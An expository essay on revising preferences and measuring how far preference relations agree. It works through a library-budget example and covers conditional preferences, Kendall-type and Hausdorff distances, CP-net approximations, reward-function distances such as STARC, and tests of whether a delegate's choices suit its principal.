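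A discovery may require only adding a condition to an existing preference. In another of Cadilhac and colleagues' cases, a diner who prefers fish to soup tries turmeric for the first time. She now prefers soup when there is turmeric and still prefers fish when there isn't, and her preference for coffee over tea doesn't change. Similarly, if the manager learns that the university may open its reading room, she can keep her preference for evenings over the branch if the room stays closed, and reconsider only what she prefers if it opens.

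For preferences that serve another goal, Cadilhac and colleagues suggest multiplying utility by probability. A shopper prefers the car to the bus but learns that the car parks are full. Suppose shopping by car has a utility of 10 and a 0.1 chance of success, while shopping by bus has a utility of 6 and a 0.9 chance. The products are 1 and 5.4, so she normally switches to the bus. But any utilities fit her original ranking if the car's is higher. If the car's were 100, its product would be 10 and she wouldn't switch. Cadilhac and colleagues allow an agent to choose utilities that avoid revising its preferences, so the agent can easily evade the rule.

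### Priorities that move with the agent's state

An agent's preferences can appear to change without being revised. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a program whose priorities depend on its situation. One part had already learned how to act under many weightings of achievement, energy and safety. Another part, a neural network trained only to keep the agent going as long as possible, sets the weights based on the current state.

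Suppose, with invented numbers, that heading for a battery is worth 6 for energy and 1 for achievement, while picking fruit is worth 1 for energy and 6 for achievement. If the network gives energy a weight of 0.8 and achievement 0.2, the battery scores 5 and the fruit 2. If the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the battery scores 2.5 and the fruit 4.5, so the agent picks the fruit.

Liu and colleagues report that the agent learned to switch priorities with the context, for example from energy to achievement once it could no longer replenish its energy. It also kept its priorities for a while instead of changing them at every step, and it outperformed the fixed and hand-written weightings they tried. They tested it only in small artificial worlds of their own. The network can choose only among behaviours that the other part has learned, so missing behaviours limit how well the agent can do. They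 call this regulation of priorities "emotional" but don't claim that the program feels anything.

The agent's highest goal never changes, and the same state always produces the same weights. In effect, it has one conditional preference that puts energy first in some states and achievement first in others. If the manager always puts the roof first in wet winters and the evenings first in dry ones, she should also write that condition into her ranking once instead of revising the ranking whenever the weather changes.

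### Revising too much or too little

An agent that revises too readily repeatedly reverses the same comparison with no new fact or experience to explain the change. The manager might notice that her ranking agrees with whoever spoke to her last, or that she keeps paying to start work and then to stop it. She can count how many of her reversals she undoes within a year. If the count is high, she should probably wait longer before acting on a new judgement, or look for a condition she has left out. Another warning sign is that a single new comparison leads her to withdraw judgements about unrelated goals.

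Revising too little is harder to notice, because an agent that never questions a judgement may never meet the evidence against it. One sign is a growing number of exceptions. If the manager has overruled "roof first" in four of the last five budgets, she no longer holds that preference in its original form. Other signs are that she keeps spending on a goal she has already reached, or that she repeatedly finds certain goals disappointing once achieved but ranks them no lower. If experience changes her aspiration levels but never her ranking, she should ask why. She can date each judgement and recheck a few of the oldest every year, starting with those that decide how she spends her money. Her own choices may also keep her from testing a belief. If she stays closed in the evenings because she believes nobody would come, she would have to open for a few evenings and count the readers to find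 out.

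## Measuring how far two preference relations agree

After revising her ranking, the library manager may want to know how much it differs from last year's. The same question comes up when one person acts for another. The library's board, for example, might check how well her preferences match its own before it lets her spend the budget. An agent that has simplified its judgements also needs to know what it lost by doing so. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) adds a case where outside rules take priority, such as a hiring committee whose preferences must comply with diversity laws.

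### Contradiction and extension

Suppose the board ranks the roof (R) first, then the archive (D), evening opening (H) and the branch (B). The treasurer's order is H, R, D, B. The manager keeps her original relation, in which she ranks R above H and D, and both of those above B, but doesn't rank H and D against each other.

Two relations contradict each other on a pair if they strictly rank it in opposite directions. The board differs from the manager only in ranking D above H, a pair she hasn't judged, so it doesn't contradict her. The treasurer ranks H above D, and contradicts the manager by ranking evening opening above the roof.

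One relation extends another if it keeps all of the other's judgements and keeps the strict preferences strict. The board's ranking extends the manager's, but the treasurer's doesn't. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) calls an extension that leaves no pair unranked a "completion". The manager's relation has three completions, because she could put H above D, put D above H, or call them equally good.

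Two relations can be incompatible without contradicting each other on any pair. Suppose one trustee has judged only that R is better than H and D is better than B, while another has judged only that H is better than D and B is better than R. They have judged no pair in common, but together their judgements form a circle in which R is better than H, H than D, D than B, and B than R, so no ranking extends both. Someone merging two relations therefore has to look for circles as well as reversed pairs.

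### Counting the pairs

The statistician Maurice Kendall's distance between two strict, complete rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The board and the treasurer disagree on how to rank R against H and H against D, so the distance between their rankings is 2. With four goals, the largest possible distance is 6.

The manager's relation needs a rule for H against D. Ronald Fagin and his co-authors, in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, extended Kendall's distance to rankings with ties by adding a penalty p for each pair that is tied in one ranking and ordered in the other. If c is the number of reversed pairs and s the number of pairs ordered on one side only, the distance is

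$$K_p = c + p\,s$$

Loreggia and colleagues apply the same formula to relations with unranked pairs. With p = ½, the manager's preference relation is at distance 0.5 from the board's and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from the treasurer's.

A penalty of one half is the manager's expected disagreement with the board if she tossed a coin to rank H against D. With no penalty, someone who had ranked nothing would be at distance zero from everybody. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), which scores voting rules by how consistent their results are, includes a penalty for this reason, since a rule that always declared a tie between all the candidates would otherwise get a perfect score.

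Penalties between zero and one half cause a different problem. The distance from the board to the treasurer should not exceed the distance from the board to the manager plus the distance from the manager to the treasurer. The direct distance is 2 and the other two add up to p + (1 + p), so the condition fails if p is below ½. According to *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), Fagin and his co-authors proved that the distance meets all the usual requirements when p is between ½ and 1.

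Within that range, the choice of p can still change who counts as closer to the board. Suppose a new trustee has put the roof first but hasn't ranked the other three goals against each other. This trustee's distance from the board is 3p, while the treasurer's is 2 for any p. The trustee is therefore closer than the treasurer when p is below ⅔ and further away when p is above it. For example, the trustee's distance is 1.5 at p = ½ and 2.7 at p = 0.9.

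The right value of p depends on what people do about the pairs they haven't ranked. A trustee with no opinion on a pair does little harm if they ask the board before acting, but may do a lot of harm if they just pick one. A single number hides this difference, so the board can report reversals and missing judgements separately. The trustee has no reversals and three missing judgements, while the treasurer has two reversals and no missing judgements.

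### When an unranked pair is not a tie

Ties sort goals into levels of equally good goals. The manager's relation happens to have the same shape, with R at the top, H and D in the middle and B at the bottom, so the formula for ties fits it unchanged. But she prefers the improved archive D⁺ to D, and if she can't rank H against either version, no arrangement in levels can include D⁺.

Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, compare such relations through the strict rankings that fit them. Two rankings fit the manager's relation: R, H, D, B and R, D, H, B. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance between the closest pair of fitting rankings, one from each relation. It is 0 between the manager and the board, whose ranking is one of the two, and 1 between the manager and the treasurer. The Hausdorff distance is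 found by measuring how far each fitting ranking, on either side, is from the closest one on the other side, and taking the largest result. It is 1 for the board and 2 for the treasurer.

The nearest-neighbour distance can show whether two people could still come to agree, since it is zero exactly when a single strict ranking fits both relations. But it is a poor measure of how far apart two people are. For example, the manager is 0 from the board and 1 from the treasurer, yet the board and the treasurer are 2 apart, which is more than those two distances combined. The Hausdorff distance avoids this problem, but it is pessimistic because it assumes people will fill the gaps in their preferences in the least convenient way.

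The nearest-neighbour and Hausdorff distances are both quick to compute for rankings with ties. Brandenburg and colleagues proved that when one of the relations has gaps that don't form levels, finding the nearest-neighbour distance is NP-complete, and finding the Hausdorff distance is comparably hard. One reason is that filling one gap can then fill another. If the manager decides that H is better than D⁺, she has also decided that H is better than D. Counting reversed and missing pairs is still easy, so it is the better choice for a long list.

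None of these measures distinguishes a manager who can't compare H and D from one who finds them equally good. An older measure does, and *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) names it after John Kemeny, Laurie Snell and Kenneth Bogart. It counts the "at least as good as" judgements that appear in one relation but not the other. Half that count gives the same 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for the library. But a trustee who called H and D equally good and agreed with the manager on everything else would be 1 away from her, as far as a trustee who only reversed one of her rankings. That seems too far, since she could adopt the first trustee's view without withdrawing any of her own judgements.

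### Disagreement near the top

Kendall's distance gives every reversed pair the same weight. Suppose one trustee swaps R and D in the board's ranking R, D, H, B, and another swaps H and B. Both are at distance 1 from the board. If the council offers a list of projects and will fund one, the first trustee chooses differently from the board whenever the list includes both R and D, which is true of four of the eleven possible lists of two or more projects. The second chooses differently only when the list contains just H and B.

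Nishimura and Ok's top-difference distance uses this idea. For every list, it counts the options that are maximal under one relation but not the other, then adds up the counts. The first trustee's distance from the board is 8, and the second's is 2. With five goals, swapping the top two gives a distance of 16, while swapping the bottom two still gives 2.

| Measure | Manager and board | Manager and treasurer | Board and treasurer |
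|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, penalty ½ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pairs, penalty 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hausdorff | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-difference | 2 | 10 | 12 |

By all five measures, the board is closer to the manager than the treasurer is. But the treasurer is three times as far from the manager as the board is if we count pairs with a penalty of one half, and five times as far by top-difference, because the reversal involves her first choice.

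The top-difference distance also doesn't distinguish a tie from a gap, because both leave the same options maximal. Replacing the manager's gap with a tie therefore gives a complete relation at distance zero from hers. Nishimura and Ok suggest measuring indecision by the distance to the nearest complete relation, so her indecision would be zero. But if she is comparing D, D⁺ and H, the nearest complete relation ranks D⁺ and H equally, with D below them, and is at distance 1 from hers.

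They proved that the nearest complete relation is always a completion, so filling the gaps this way never reverses a judgement, but it can add judgements that the agent has no reason to accept. If an agent has said only that achieving a set of goals is better than achieving only some of them, the nearest complete relation ranks sets by how many goals they contain. This counting rule depends on how the agent divides up its goals.

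In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii give some disagreements more weight without counting lists. They work on search engines, where moving a relevant page matters more than moving an irrelevant one, and a change near the top matters more than one further down. They add weights for both to Kendall's distance. The manager could likewise give more weight to the goals that would be hardest to undo, but she would then have to justify the weights.

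### Distance between CP-nets

Relations are harder to compare when people state them as CP-nets, which are tables of conditional preferences. Computing the exact distance between two CP-nets requires working out how each one ranks every pair of outcomes. Nine yes-or-no features give 130,816 pairs, and even one pair can be hard to work out.

Loreggia and colleagues also offer a proof that the distance is hard to compute, based on the difficulty of telling whether two CP-nets produce the same order. The proof doesn't seem to cover the networks they study, which exclude cycles and redundant links. They say two such networks produce the same order only if their tables are the same, which is easy to check. For networks whose features can share a common order, they conjecture that the distance is hard to compute but leave the question open.

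Their first approximation avoids listing the outcomes. It assumes that the features can be put in a single order that, in both networks, places parents before the features that depend on them. This order turns each network into a complete ranking of outcomes, in which differences in the first feature take priority. The approximation is the share of outcome pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and it can be calculated directly from the rows that differ between the two networks' tables.

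In the library, suppose the manager wants evening opening only if the roof is repaired, while a trustee wants it either way. Both prefer a repaired roof. Their preference tables differ in one row, and their complete rankings reverse one pair out of six, so the approximate distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. But only the manager's tables rank a repaired roof with closed evenings against an unrepaired roof with open ones. With a penalty of one half for that pair, the exact total is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25. The approximation is too low because it fills in the trustee's missing preference with one that matches the manager's. If the trustee had differed from the manager only in preferring the roof unrepaired, the approximate distance would have been 4/6, since a row for the first feature affects more pairs.

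A second approximation doesn't require a common order of features. Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on randomly generated networks, using each to judge which of two networks was closer to a third. The first was wrong about 9 per cent of the time and the second about 13 per cent. With nine features, the exact calculation took 33 seconds per pair and the approximations took 0.027 seconds.

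Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, then trained a neural network to estimate the distance from the tables. With seven features, its average error was about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.037 for the second approximation, and it took about 0.14 milliseconds per comparison instead of 4.65. Its lead was smaller on the easier task of placing each distance in one of ten bands, where both methods were off by about a third of a band on average with seven features. Training also requires exact distances for many examples, which become very slow to calculate as features are added. All these tests used random preferences. People's preferences probably have more structure, so the error rates may not apply to them.

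A different notation can make the problem easier. *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Li and Kazimipour, 2018) gives an exact and efficient way to count disagreements between agents who always settle the most important feature first. A budget complicates the comparison because it rules out some outcomes, and disagreement about those does no harm. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) adapts the comparison of CP-nets to such cases.

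### Distance between reward functions

Designers of learning programs face a similar problem when they want to know how close a reward function learned from examples is to the intended one. Comparing the two functions' values directly is misleading. A change of unit can make equivalent reward functions look far apart, and a reward function with tiny values is almost equal to its negative even though the two rank everything in opposite orders.

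Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore compare the orders that reward functions give to policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They proceed in three steps:

1. They remove differences that can't affect the order, such as a bonus for entering a situation that the agent pays back on leaving it, or a shift of reward between the possible results of an action that leaves the average unchanged.
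2. They divide by the size of what remains, so that a change of unit makes no difference.
3. They measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Ranking the goals in the same order isn't enough, because a policy can choose between goals by tossing a coin. Suppose one function values the roof, evening opening and the archive at 10, 6 and 5, and another values them at 10, 9 and 0. Both rank the three goals in the same order. But a coin toss between the roof and the archive is worth 7.5 under the first function, more than the 6 for evening opening, and 5 under the second, less than the 9 for evening opening.

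Skalse and colleagues also proved that the distance limits the harm from using the wrong function. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that the learned function ranks at least as high as its old one. Its loss under the true function is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance is also necessary for a small worst-case loss. They describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance. But the constant depends on the environment and may be large, so a designer can't get a safe threshold from the theorem.

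In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the measured distance between the two functions had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong one. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, which remove fewer irrelevant differences, reached 0.778 and 0.782. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances put four alternative functions in the expected order of closeness to the true one. The closest was equivalent to the true function, so its distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the opposite function was 1.71. Such estimates can help a designer choose between candidates, but they don't show that any candidate is close to the true function.

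More recent work differs on how much of the order should match. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) arranges its measures from weak to strong. The weakest, the best-response distance, is the total true reward lost by always taking the action that the current estimate ranks first. If the true values are 10 for the roof and 6 for evening opening, and the estimate ranks evening opening first in three years out of five, the distance is 3 × 4 = 12. Mistakes lower in the ranking don't add to this distance. The strongest measures require the estimated reward values to match the true ones.

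*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), by contrast, compares whole rankings. Its trajectory alignment coefficient compares how two reward functions rank a large and varied set of possible courses of events, including those far from the top. It takes this approach partly because finding the best policy in the environments it studies would take too much computation. Comparing whole rankings also covers situations in which the favourite isn't available, though the top of the ranking is enough for someone who knows what the options will be.

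### Agreement on choices

The manager knows roughly what her options will be, because they depend on her budget. Suppose each person compares sets of goals with the lifting rule, under which one goal outweighs any number of lower-ranked goals.

| Budget | Manager | Board | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | H or D | D | H |
| 6 | R | R | H |
| 8 | R | R | H and D |
| 10 | R with H, or R with D | R with D | R with H |

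With the usual budget of 10, the manager has no objection to the treasurer's plan, even though the treasurer's preferences are three times as far from hers as the board's are. The manager and the treasurer contradict each other only on R against H, which makes no difference here because the library can afford both, but is decisive with a budget of 6 or 8.

A longer list makes the mismatch between distance and choice worse. Suppose she adds six goals that each cost more than 10. Someone who reversed all 15 pairs among those six would be at distance 15 from her and would choose exactly as she does. The board is at distance 0.5 from her because it lacks a single judgement, yet that judgement determines how it spends 4 of its 10.

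The table also shows an asymmetry that a distance cannot express, because a distance is the same in both directions. If the board chooses for the manager, it always picks a plan she accepts, but if she chooses for the board and tosses a coin between H and D, then at budgets of 4 and 10 she will half the time pick a plan the board ranks lower. Someone deciding whom to trust with a budget should therefore ask whether the delegate's choices are acceptable to the principal, and not only how similar their rankings are. If the principal can put values on the plans, the loss from each unacceptable choice is more informative than the number of such choices.

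The board can run such a test by taking the budgets of the last few years and those it thinks likely in future, asking the manager what she would do with each, and comparing her answers with its own. It should let her answer "either". The same test works for a computer program that acts for someone, including a language model whose stated ranking may not match what it does.

But a disagreement may not show up under past budgets. If the library has had 10 to spend every year, the treasurer's record will look perfect until the council cuts the budget. The board can use each contradiction on the list to design a test. For R against H, it needs a budget that covers either goal but not both, so at least 6 and less than 10. It can ask the treasurer now how to spend 8.
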